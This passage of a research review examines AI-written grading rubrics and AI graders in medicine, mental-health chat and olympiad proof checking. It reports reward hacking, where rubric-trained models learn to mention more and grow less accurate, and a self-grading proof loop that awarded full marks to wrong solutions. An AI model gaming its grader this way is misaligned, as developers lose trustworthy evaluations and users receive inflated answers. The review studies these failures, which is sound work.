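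This is far above the 27.2 that ClinAlign achieved with nearly the same base model. The comparison isn't controlled, because the questions differed and Zhu and colleagues trained for much longer. Still, the result shows that a developer can score high on this test without paying physicians to correct anything. Two medical experts who did not know where the criteria came from rated 99% of the agreed criteria clinically relevant, compared with 86–87% of those from a single AI model. They judged criteria for only 17 questions and saw no physician-written criteria for comparison.

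AI-written criteria have also come to match clinicians' in a narrower task, checking the notes that an AI system writes during medical appointments. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had two clinicians write separate rubrics for each of 823 cases and OpenAI's o3 write a third. They then ranked ten notes per case by each rubric and measured how well the rankings agreed, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. For the first four versions of the note-writing system, the clinicians' rubrics agreed better with each other (0.47 to 0.57) than with the AI's (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three versions, they agreed about as well with the AI's (0.42 to 0.46) as with each other (0.38 to 0.43).

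A clinician's rubric took 17.7 minutes to write and cost about $29.50, while the AI's cost two cents. But much of the convergence came from better notes. Once most notes scored close to 100%, the clinicians' rubrics could barely distinguish between them, and the rankings those rubrics produced diverged. The task also suits an AI author because it can read the conversation that the note should reflect. Canvas Medical, which makes the note-writing system, paid for the study.

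The same study shows that a clinician can know which note is better and still fail to turn the reason into criteria that a grader can apply. Clinicians picked the best and worst note for each case, and their rubric counted as valid only if it reliably scored the best one higher. Just over half of the 5,797 rubrics they created passed.

### Where AI-written criteria fail

The strongest evidence for having people write the criteria comes from outside medicine. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers to questions about science, code, safety and general topics. Nine annotators, including practitioners and doctoral students, wrote criteria for each question without seeing the answers. AI graders then chose the better answer in each pair, using either these criteria or their own.

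GPT-5.1 agreed with the human preference on 54.6% of pairs when it used its own criteria, barely better than guessing, and on 82.9% when it used the human criteria. The gap was between 22 and 28 points for all seven AI models tested, and sampling more criteria or revising them repeatedly did not close it. Human judges also did worse with the AI's criteria. On a sample of 100 pairs, they were right 61% of the time, compared with 92% when they used human criteria.

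The worst failures concerned safety, where one method's accuracy rose from 25% to 91% when it used human criteria. The AI models tended to write criteria that treated doing what the user asked as the mark of a good answer, so a proper refusal was penalised. They made a similar mistake when a question lacked necessary information. One user asked what savings of 120,000 would come to after 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human criteria required asking for the rate, while the AI's rewarded a calculation based on a guess. A medical chatbot that guesses a missing dose or diagnosis would make the same error.

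The gap would be smaller on ordinary questions, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs in which the worse answer looked better, for example because it was longer. Their AI models also wrote criteria from the question alone, whereas GPT-5.1 in ClinAlign had two answers and the physicians' choice between them. The best AI criteria in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment drew on a reference answer. AI models seem to write much better criteria when someone gives them a hint about what a good answer looks like.

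More elaborate methods have not closed the gap on these pairs. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics per question and keep the one that best separated a strong model's answers from a weak model's. GPT-5.1 then looked for missing criteria and discarded any that the weak model met more often than the strong one. When the resulting rubrics gave the two answers in a pair clearly different scores, they picked the preferred answer 59.8% of the time. On HealthBench, their ranking of eight models' answers had a correlation of only 0.39 with the ranking by physicians' criteria.

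Training on these criteria still raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by a fifth, as graded on the physicians' criteria. This is probably because a small model makes many mistakes that are obvious enough to catch even with rough criteria, whereas most of the eight models in the ranking were much stronger and probably differed in subtler ways. If so, the good results from training small models on AI-written criteria may not carry over to a leading developer's best model. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the AI's criteria. Their employer, Handshake AI, supplies such experts, but the correlations in their paper support the recommendation.

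### Training on checklists and testing on checklists

Nearly all of the medical results above have the same weakness. AI graders marked the models' answers against checklists in both training and testing, so a model could score well by learning which answers such graders mark highly.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how this happens even when the grader marks every criterion correctly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the figures. AI graders preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, answers had become more complete by about 1.1 points, but less concise by 2.9 and less factually correct by 0.9. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that an answer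 could meet by mentioning something, so the model had learned to mention more.

ClinAlign is open to the same problem, because GPT-5.1 was instructed to phrase every criterion as something a good answer does. It has some protection because its training questions and criteria did not come from HealthBench, and because Qwen3-32B graded the training while GPT-4.1 is HealthBench's standard grader. A model that had only learned one grader's mistakes would gain less when another grader marked its answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) routinely checks for this by having a stronger grader from another company's model family mark the same answers every 20 training steps. But adding a second grader cannot show that the criteria leave out something important.

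Results on other tests were mixed. Lyu and colleagues' models improved greatly on general requests, but an AI grader scored those answers too and may favour longer ones. Although Zhu and colleagues' small model gained 33 points on HealthBench Hard, its scores on five other medical tests, mostly multiple choice, changed by between −4.6 and +3.5 points, so the training added little medical knowledge. The training may still have improved how the model used its existing knowledge, for instance by getting it to add a warning it would previously have left out, which a multiple-choice exam would not measure. Blinded physicians could compare answers from before and after training to judge whether they had become more useful or only longer, but none of these training experiments included such a comparison.

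One of Zhu and colleagues' scoring changes addresses the incentive to say too much. Under yes-or-no marking, a false statement about a required point scores the same as omitting it, so a model loses nothing by guessing. They gave a correct statement +1, a missing one 0 and a wrong one −1. The score on HealthBench Hard rose from 32.7 to 36.4, and the answers became shorter. The penalty still depends on the grader noticing the error. In one training example, two answers calculated a radiation dose rate, and one gave a figure that was too high by a factor of 3,600. The grader marked both answers correct on all seven criteria, including the criterion that stated the right figure.

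## Mental-health conversations and clinicians who disagree

In most of the medical experiments so far, the criteria rested on facts. Whether ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin is a factual question, so a physician who knows the answer can correct one who has forgotten it. Conversations with people in distress involve fewer such facts. Two competent clinicians can agree on what a reply says and still disagree about whether a chatbot should have said it.

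### What OpenAI's clinicians did

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They wrote ideal answers to mental-health prompts, rated and analysed the models' answers, and advised on the general approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, which it calls taxonomies, for conversations involving psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Outside experts reviewed its definitions. If a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts, for example, the model should take the fear seriously without agreeing that it is happening.

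Such conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It therefore also ran tests on conversations chosen because a model was likely to handle them badly:

| Area | Answers complying with the guides, August 2025 GPT-5 | Same test, updated GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings: fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o |
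|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The compliance figures come from automated tests with more than 1,000 conversations in each area. For the last column, psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 answers.

The table's automated and clinician results can't be compared directly. In the psychosis test, answers that broke the guides fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, while the clinicians saw a reduction of only 39%. But the automated test compared the new model with the GPT-5 of two months earlier, and the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. The automated grader also checked answers against OpenAI's guides, while the clinicians judged whether an answer was desirable. These numbers therefore don't show whether the grader was too generous. For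 a direct comparison, OpenAI would need the grader and the clinicians to mark the same answers from the same two models.

The clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of their verdicts. OpenAI calls this fair reliability, but the figures appear to be raw percentages, not corrected for agreement by chance. Kappa, which makes that correction, would be 0.42 to 0.54 if the clinicians rejected half the answers, but 0.09 to 0.28 if they rejected one in five.

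OpenAI has since handed much of the routine grading to AI. An addendum to the GPT-5 system card describes new standing tests for emotional reliance and mental health, scored by language models. Clinicians have moved towards setting the rules. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when the system should write a note, how much the earlier context matters, and for how long. In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so readers can't tell how often the model still fails.

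Some improvements don't depend on the model's wording. OpenAI also added a feature that connects people at risk of suicide with someone they trust, but Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that a person in crisis could have difficulty setting it up.

Some outside evidence suggests that the replies have improved. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of leading AI models. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as a request for a story or roleplay about suicide. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test, developed with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts, that goes beyond emergencies to include everyday stress and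 difficult relationships. Developers need clinical judgement more in these less obvious cases, but clinicians also have more room to disagree about them.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examines how far clinicians differ. The researchers wrote 90 prompts from imaginary users, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every prompt. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together learning the rubric and practising on examples. Each then independently rated all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them.

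In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three outlooks. One put safety first, asking of each reply "could this hurt someone?" and mostly passing those that couldn't. Another cared most about whether the user would stay engaged and seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure if it made the user close the chat. The third stressed cultural context. A chatbot can't determine how isolated its users are or whom they can turn to, so this psychiatrist wanted it to state its limits explicitly.

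The table gives each psychiatrist's average rating and the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater. On both harm factors, the best score is 5, which means no harm.

| Factor | Safety first | Engagement | Cultural context | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.09 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.16 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.19 |
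| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.20 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.20 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.26 |
| Practical next steps | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.27 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.30 |

By convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and every factor was well below that threshold. The ICC across all ratings was 0.27, so only about a quarter of the variation came from real differences between the answers.

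The psychiatrists' ratings were closer than these numbers make them seem. Four capable models tend to give similar answers, and the ICC is low when the answers differ little, even if raters are usually within a point of one another. On average, a rating was about half a point from the mean of the three psychiatrists' ratings. Still, preference training depends on telling similar answers apart, and one psychiatrist's rating was a poor guide to which of two answers another would prefer.

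Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was worst where the stakes were highest. The psychiatrists' ratings were on average 0.60 points from the mean for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They disagreed as much about hallucinations (0.60) as about suicide. The gap between suicide and ADHD is small on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26, and it looks larger because ADHD had the lowest disagreement of the ten topics. But seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm, so there is no sign that clinicians agree more when a life may be at risk.

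The paper wrongly describes the psychiatrist who stressed cultural context as seeing the most potential for harm. Under the rubric, that psychiatrist's ratings of 4.73 and 4.78 mean almost none. Unless the psychiatrist misread the scale, the strictest rater of empathy and disclaimers was the least concerned about harm. All three raters scored the answers at about 4 or higher on harm, so they broadly agreed that the answers were not dangerous. They disagreed most about how warm a chatbot should be and what it should say about itself.

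### A standard that neither clinician holds

Developers usually average the scores when raters disagree. On boundaries, the safety-first psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4, and the psychiatrist who stressed cultural context gave 163 of those a 2. The average for those 163 is 3, which in the rubric describes an answer that has a partial disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor" but is still slightly too directive. Neither psychiatrist had rated the answers that way. One thought that suggesting professional help made the chatbot's role clear enough, and the other thought a necessary disclaimer was missing.

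A model trained with the same arithmetic can learn to write replies that nobody wanted. Suppose two clinicians consider only a rating of 4 or 5 acceptable. One thinks a chatbot must always say plainly that it is an AI and not a professional, while the other thinks such reminders drive desperate people away.

| Reply | Clinician who wants the reminder | Clinician who opposes it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
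| Opens with a plain reminder | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Has no reminder | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Ends with "I may not be the best one to ask" | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Each clinician has a clear and consistent standard, but a model trained on the averages would learn to write the third reply, which both clinicians reject.

Averaging two clinicians' ratings is harmless when one reply can satisfy both. If one wants a crisis line and the other wants warmth, a warm reply that includes a crisis line gets high ratings from both and the highest average. Averaging causes problems only on questions where the clinicians want incompatible things, and a developer who looks only at the averages can't tell which questions those are.

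### What laypeople miss and AI graders catch

*What Users Cannot See* gives a reason for caution about letting ordinary users settle such questions, even though they receive the replies. In that study, laypeople agreed with one another much less than two clinically trained raters did.

The researchers took 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post once without special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. AI graders then scored every reply for soothing, reframing and endorsing. For example, if someone wrote that their sister forgot their birthday out of spite, a reply could soothe them by saying that the hurt is understandable, reframe the event by suggesting that the sister may have been overwhelmed, or endorse their view by agreeing that she was spiteful.

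Replies written in the role of a friend or a therapist were more soothing than ordinary replies. But the friend replies endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist replies did the opposite. The friend replies agreed with the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist replies did.

The 94 laypeople who judged a sample of the replies rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. They also often missed endorsement when asked to look for it. Both trained raters had marked 30 instances, which were the clear cases, and a majority vote of about three laypeople found 18 of them, or 60%. With so few instances, the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Preference labels from users would therefore give a developer little reason to discourage a chatbot from confirming people's grievances.

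The study did not measure whether endorsement does harm. Sometimes the sister really was spiteful, and agreeing with someone who has been treated badly can be the right response.

The two AI graders agreed with each other about endorsement more than either group of people did, with a kappa of 0.75. A clinical psychologist had helped write the definitions, and the AI models applied them to almost 9,000 replies. This division of labour resembles HealthBench's and seems sensible. However, the trained raters came from a university counselling programme and marked only 60 replies. They often disagreed about endorsement, so their average, which the AI graders matched fairly well, may again be a view that neither rater held. Consistent grading makes a disputed standard easier to apply without resolving the disagreement about it.

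### What a disagreement means

Whether a developer should remove disagreement, average it or preserve it depends on why it asked clinicians in the first place. Coyne, who distinguishes annotators who extend the developer's judgement, supply evidence or exercise authority, draws different practical advice from each role. Applied to some invented questions about mental-health chats, it looks like this:

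| The annotator's role | Example | What disagreement probably means | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgement | Does this reply follow our self-harm policy? | Someone misread the policy, or it is unclear | Overrule the label or clarify the policy |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this the right crisis line for the user's country? | Someone is wrong | Check, or go with the majority |
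| Evidence about people's views | Would most patients find this reply patronising? | Patients are divided | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | Must a chatbot always say that it is not a professional? | People want different things | Settle it by a fair procedure, such as a vote |

Clinicians are well placed to answer the question about the crisis line, though it would be more natural to ask patients for their own views. According to Coyne, clinicians have no special standing on the last question. A developer may also decide some such matters itself, and Coyne sees an advantage in that because it makes clear who is responsible for any harm.

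Clinical evidence has limits even on factual questions, such as whether a reply makes suicide less likely. A meta-analysis that Jafari and colleagues cite found that clinicians judged suicide risk only slightly better than chance. The psychiatrists in their study also pointed out that a reply's effects may take months to appear, when no rater is watching.

Confusing the company's role with the experts' can cause problems. Coyne warns that if the instructions don't make clear whose standard to apply, some annotators will follow company policy and others their own convictions, making the labels inconsistent. A company may also suggest that independent experts made a decision it made itself, so that responsibility appears to pass to them. OpenAI's results could be misread this way. Clinicians reviewed its guides, but the 92% compliance rate measures how often the model's replies met OpenAI's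 definition of a good reply, not how often clinicians approved of them.

### More raters and better rubrics

Jafari and colleagues studied only three psychiatrists. All three had trained in the United States, and the researchers chose them partly for their different specialties and orientations, which probably increased disagreement. The study shows that careful, certified experts can disagree this much, but three people are too few to show how common each outlook is.

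Larger panels disagree too. OpenAI's clinicians split on roughly a quarter of their verdicts, and the physicians who checked HealthBench's grader disagreed almost as often on general medical questions. Psychiatrists also differ over real patients. In field trials of the current American diagnostic manual, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Much larger collections of ratings now exist, and they can show the range of opinion much better than three people can. *CounselBench*, for example, contains 2,000 expert evaluations of answers and was built with the help of 100 mental-health professionals.

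Adding raters does make an average more stable. If one rater's ICC is *r*, the reliability of an average over *k* raters is

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

At the overall ICC of 0.27, averaging the ratings of three psychiatrists gives a reliability of about 0.53, and averaging nine gives 0.77, which counts as excellent. For boundaries, where the ICC was 0.09, a developer would need about 32 psychiatrists to reach a similar level. But a reliable average is only one that another panel from the same pool would reproduce. If half the pool wants a reminder in every reply and half opposes it, 32 psychiatrists will produce the half-hearted disclaimer more consistently than three. A developer who recruited mostly from one half would get a different but equally reliable answer.

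Better rubrics are more promising. In Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, four clinicians drew up a five-part checklist for replies to people at very high risk. It covers whether a reply acknowledges the danger, expresses concern, encourages the person to seek help, gives specific resources and invites them to continue the conversation. Agreement beyond chance was 0.775, far higher than any in Jafari and colleagues' study, because raters only had to say whether a reply contained each item.

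Some of the psychiatrists' disagreement seems to come from a fault in the rubric that such a checklist would fix. To earn a 4 on boundaries, a reply had to state the chatbot's role clearly and recommend professional care where appropriate. A reply that recommended a therapist but never mentioned being an AI did not fit any level well. The safety-first psychiatrist gave credit for the referral, while the one who stressed cultural context marked replies down for the missing statement and gave 92% of all answers a 2. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed on nearly every answer if the researchers had asked about the two requirements separately.

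They would still have disagreed about how many points to deduct for the missing statement. A checklist moves that disagreement to whoever chooses the items and their weights, in Sentio's case a panel of four. This is still progress, because a developer can see one explicit decision about reminders and argue over it, whereas that decision is hard to see in 360 ratings.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that further training would help, because raters who talk for long enough may simply conform. They take the interviews as evidence that the raters differ on principle. The ratings support this for boundaries, where the gap was large and consistent. The interviews are weaker evidence, because the psychiatrists were explaining scores they had already given. Each psychiatrist also rated every answer only once, so nobody knows how often they would have scored the same answer differently a second time.

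Research on business ideas suggests that both problems are real. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, had experts score proposals again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. The reported percentages would fit as few as eight repeated scores, so the exact rate means little. The researchers also tried to make a small Llama model score proposals as each of nine experts would. They edited what the model had learned, using either the expert's background alone or the background plus the expert's own account of how they scored. Adding the account made the model less accurate for seven experts and more accurate for only one. A stronger model might have made better use of the accounts, but Lin and colleagues collected them after the scoring and suggest that they may have been rationalisations.

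### Keeping disagreement in the training signal

Several methods try to preserve disagreement instead of averaging it away. The simplest trains a reward model on the proportions. If two thirds of clinicians prefer a reply without a reminder, the reward model learns a score difference of ln 2, or about 0.69, in its favour. The minority view survives in the reward model but can vanish during reinforcement learning. If the starting model was equally likely to write either reply, the standard formula gives

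odds of leaving out the reminder = e^(score difference ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At β = 1 the odds are 2 to 1, matching the clinicians. At β = 0.1, a common setting in direct preference optimisation, they are 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. The model would almost never write the reply that a third of clinicians preferred.

Exactly matching the proportions of clinicians who hold each view would hardly be better. A user in crisis gains nothing from a chatbot that follows one clinical philosophy on two days out of three and another on the third. Something has to choose between the philosophies, and the methods differ mainly in what makes that choice.

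In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model predicts how each annotator would judge an item, and the developer decides which people or groups sit on the jury. Coyne treats this as a clear example of the authority role, because the developer has to say openly whose views count. Coyne also discusses a method that prioritizes the group the model currently serves worst. That protects minorities from being outvoted, but it wouldn't help with the two invented clinicians, because the half-hearted disclaimer has the highest minimum score as well as the highest average.

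Jafari and colleagues propose that clinicians state their outlook before they begin, so that every rating carries a label such as "safety first". The developer of a crisis-line tool could then give more weight to the outlook that suits callers in immediate danger. Choosing an outlook is much harder for a general chatbot, because the next user could be in crisis or idly curious. Jafari and colleagues consider switching between outlooks during a conversation an unsolved problem. The labels may also be unreliable, since the results from Lin and colleagues suggest that experts' descriptions of their own standards may be poor guides to how they judge.

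Disagreement can also serve as a warning, and Jafari and colleagues suggest that a system should act more cautiously, or call in a person, in the kinds of conversation that divide experts. Nobody then has to decide which expert is right. But the psychiatrists did not agree on what caution means. A quick referral to a hotline reduces the risk of a harmful reply, but it can also make the person feel dismissed and leave, so whether it is cautious or reckless depends on which danger is greater.

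Both papers also recommend treating each aspect of a reply separately, which looks like the most practical advice. Clinicians can check whether a crisis number is correct or whether a reply endorses a delusion, and the developer can combine those labels in the usual way. Questions such as the one about the reminder need a decision from someone with the authority to make it. Jafari and colleagues propose ordinary averaging wherever agreement is adequate, but none of their eight factors would meet their own threshold, so a developer would first have to break the factors into narrower questions.

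Neither Coyne nor Jafari and colleagues trained a model in any of these ways, so we can't tell from their work whether people in distress would get better replies. It is also difficult to teach a model an individual expert's standards. Lin and colleagues tried prompting, fine-tuning and editing models to score business proposals as particular experts would, and even the best result matched an expert's exact score less than half the time.

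## DeepSeekMath-V2 and the replacement of expert proof graders

Unlike psychiatrists who disagree about a disclaimer, mathematicians who disagree about whether a proof is correct can usually settle the matter, because whoever thinks it is wrong can point to the faulty step. Proofs should therefore suit AI graders better than conversations with people in distress, if a grader can learn to find the faulty step. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train such a grader in 2025. Mathematicians graded the first proofs, and AI models had taken over the labelling by the last rounds of training.

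### Teaching a model to grade proofs

The usual way to train a model on maths is to reward correct final answers, which a program can check. But a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is right. Many problems also ask for a proof and have no final answer to check.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) set out to build a grader that judges the argument itself. They collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had a DeepSeek model write the proofs. Mathematicians then scored a random sample, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or gap. The researchers don't report how many proofs the mathematicians scored.

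They used these scores to train an AI grader, which they call the verifier. It reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults it finds, and gives a score. Apart from a condition on the format of its reply, its reward was

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − mathematician's score|

If the mathematician scored a proof 0, the verifier received a reward of 1 for also scoring it 0, 0.5 for scoring it 0.5, and 0 for scoring it 1. The verifier doesn't use a reference solution, so in principle it can also grade proofs for unsolved problems.

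A serious weakness of this reward is that it doesn't check whether the flaws the verifier reports are real. Suppose a proof divides both sides of an equation by a − b without ruling out that a and b are equal, which would mean dividing by zero. A mathematician gives it 0. The verifier misses this error and wrongly reports that the proof ignores negative numbers, but also gives it 0. Because the two scores match, the verifier earns the full reward.

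To prevent this, the researchers had mathematicians rate the verifier's criticisms, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the faults were real and justified the score. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so the verifier would get no reward for the invented objection about negative numbers.

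On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. The real improvement may be smaller, because the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. Sound criticisms mattered for the rest of the project because the proof-writing model used them to correct its work.

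That model had a weakness of its own. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults. The researchers therefore rewarded it for honest self-assessment as well:

reward = 0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

The quality of the self-assessment depends on how close the model's own score is to the verifier's and on how the meta-verifier rates the model's reasons. A model that writes a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it explains accurately why the proof fails, and nothing if it calls the proof perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

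### Labels without mathematicians

As the proof-writing model improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labelled proofs to learn to detect them. At first the researchers gave human reviewers several of the verifier's analyses of each proof, so the reviewers only had to check the suggested faults, which is much easier than finding them. The meta-verifier had already learned to check suggested faults, so the researchers could automate this step too.

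The verifier analyses each new proof several times. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks that analysis several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score. If the checks confirm none of the reported faults, the proof gets a score of 1. All other proofs go to a mathematician or are left out of the training data.

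The following example applies the rule to the proof that divides by a − b, using invented numbers: eight analyses, five checks of each criticism and a requirement of two valid analyses.

| Analyses | Score given | Fault reported | Checks that confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 1 | None | |
| One | 0 | May divide by zero | 5 of 5 |
| One | 0 | May divide by zero | 4 of 5 |
| One | 0 | Ignores negative numbers | 1 of 5 |

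Two valid analyses gave the proof 0, so its label is 0. A majority vote would have passed it, since five of the eight analyses reported no errors. The rule suits proofs better than a vote does, because one real error breaks a proof however many readers miss it. If only one analysis had identified the division, the proof would have received no automatic label.

Repeating the analysis helps the rule catch more errors. If each analysis has a one-in-five chance of finding an error, eight independent analyses all miss it 17% of the time, and 64 all miss it less than once in a million. But the analyses come from the same model, so they aren't really independent. Errors that the model consistently misses get through, as they do with automatic labels for preference pairs, and the next verifier then learns from the wrong labels.

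In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its results agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks, but they give no figures.

People still did much of the work. The researchers wrote the grading rubric, modelling it on how mathematicians assess proofs. Mathematicians gave the first scores and rated the verifier's criticisms, and the spot checks used their judgement as the standard. They also graded the finished model's competition proofs. By their marking, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90.

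This is strong evidence that a developer doesn't need experts to keep labelling hard cases. The AI models labelled the later proofs alone, and those were harder to judge than the earlier ones. However, the researchers didn't train a comparison model with expert labels in the last two rounds, so those labels might have helped further. They also didn't try starting without experts. The results support a much smaller role for mathematicians, mostly at the beginning and the end.

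### How AI graders compare with mathematicians

Google DeepMind was more cautious about its own grader. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) presents IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems, and ProofAutoGrader, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark the answers from 0 to 7. Unlike DeepSeek's verifier, ProofAutoGrader receives a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its average scores for 14 models correlated with human experts' at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones, but the researchers still had human experts grade all their main results on the benchmark.

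The correlations are so high partly because each model's score is an average over 30 problems. If the grader is typically off by two points on a single proof and its errors are independent, its average over 30 proofs is off by only about 2 ÷ √30, or 0.4 points. That is good enough to rank models, but reinforcement learning rewards individual proofs, where the errors matter much more.

AI graders did far worse on single proofs. The researchers also had several models sort 1,000 proofs into correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect, without a reference solution. The best, OpenAI's o3, chose the same category as the human graders 54% of the time, while guessing would give about 25%. ProofAutoGrader sometimes missed high-level logical errors or marked down correct solutions for taking an unusual approach, which is what a developer would most like to encourage in a model meant for research.

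In October 2026, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues tested 20 models in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* and found that newer graders still had difficulty. Their dataset, Trojan-Bench, includes 48 solutions to six problems from the 2025 US olympiad. They planted errors in correct solutions, such as using a lemma without justifying it, and matched each error to a deduction in the marking scheme. Two experts who graded the solutions independently had a weighted kappa of 0.76. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within a point of each other 85% of the time.

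None of the models agreed with the experts that well. They stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and the marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them. The table covers four models that were given both. "Leniency" is how many points too high a model's grades were on average. The last column shows results for the researchers' own method, MABGrader, which has the model argue for each possible grade and then judge which argument is fairest.

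| Model | Kappa, most common of 16 grades | Leniency | Kappa with MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.81 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.35 |

Three of the four graders were much too generous, and asking each one 16 times didn't correct that. MABGrader helped those three, but it needs a reference solution, which doesn't exist for an open problem.

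The study is small, and these four models are well behind the best of late 2026. Its grading task also differs from DeepSeek's. Deciding how many of seven points an incomplete proof deserves is harder than deciding whether it contains an error, and mathematicians find it hard too. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded AI-written proofs of research-level problems on a four-point scale of progress. When several graded the same proof, they gave the same score only 56% of the time, but were within one point 90% of the time. An AI grader's low kappa on partial credit is therefore weak evidence that it can't tell a correct proof from an incorrect one.

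A more worrying failure occurs when a model repeatedly revises its proof in response to a grader. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier system in which Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote and graded proofs. On 28 of the 30 advanced IMO-ProofBench problems, the system produced a solution that received full marks from its own grader five times in a row. A grader that had the reference solutions judged most of these solutions completely wrong. Dang and colleagues traced this to a loophole in the original grader's instructions. The revisions had removed the errors that grader could detect but left the deeper ones in place.

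As a precaution, DeepSeek checked every candidate proof 64 times. Dang and colleagues estimate that its most intensive search could cost $3,000 per problem, including writing the proofs. That amount would also pay for many hours of a mathematician's time. They propose a cheaper safeguard. Their system extracts the doubtful step from a proof and gives it to a fresh copy of the model as a separate problem, while another copy tries to prove the opposite. Neither copy sees the persuasive argument around the step. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system scored 87.6% on the advanced problems, as marked by an AI grader, for about $9 each. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 61.9%, as marked by experts. Dang and colleagues also had experts mark runs with two older Gemini models and found that the results were close to the AI grader's, but they still regard expert grading as the gold standard.

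### What formal checking changes

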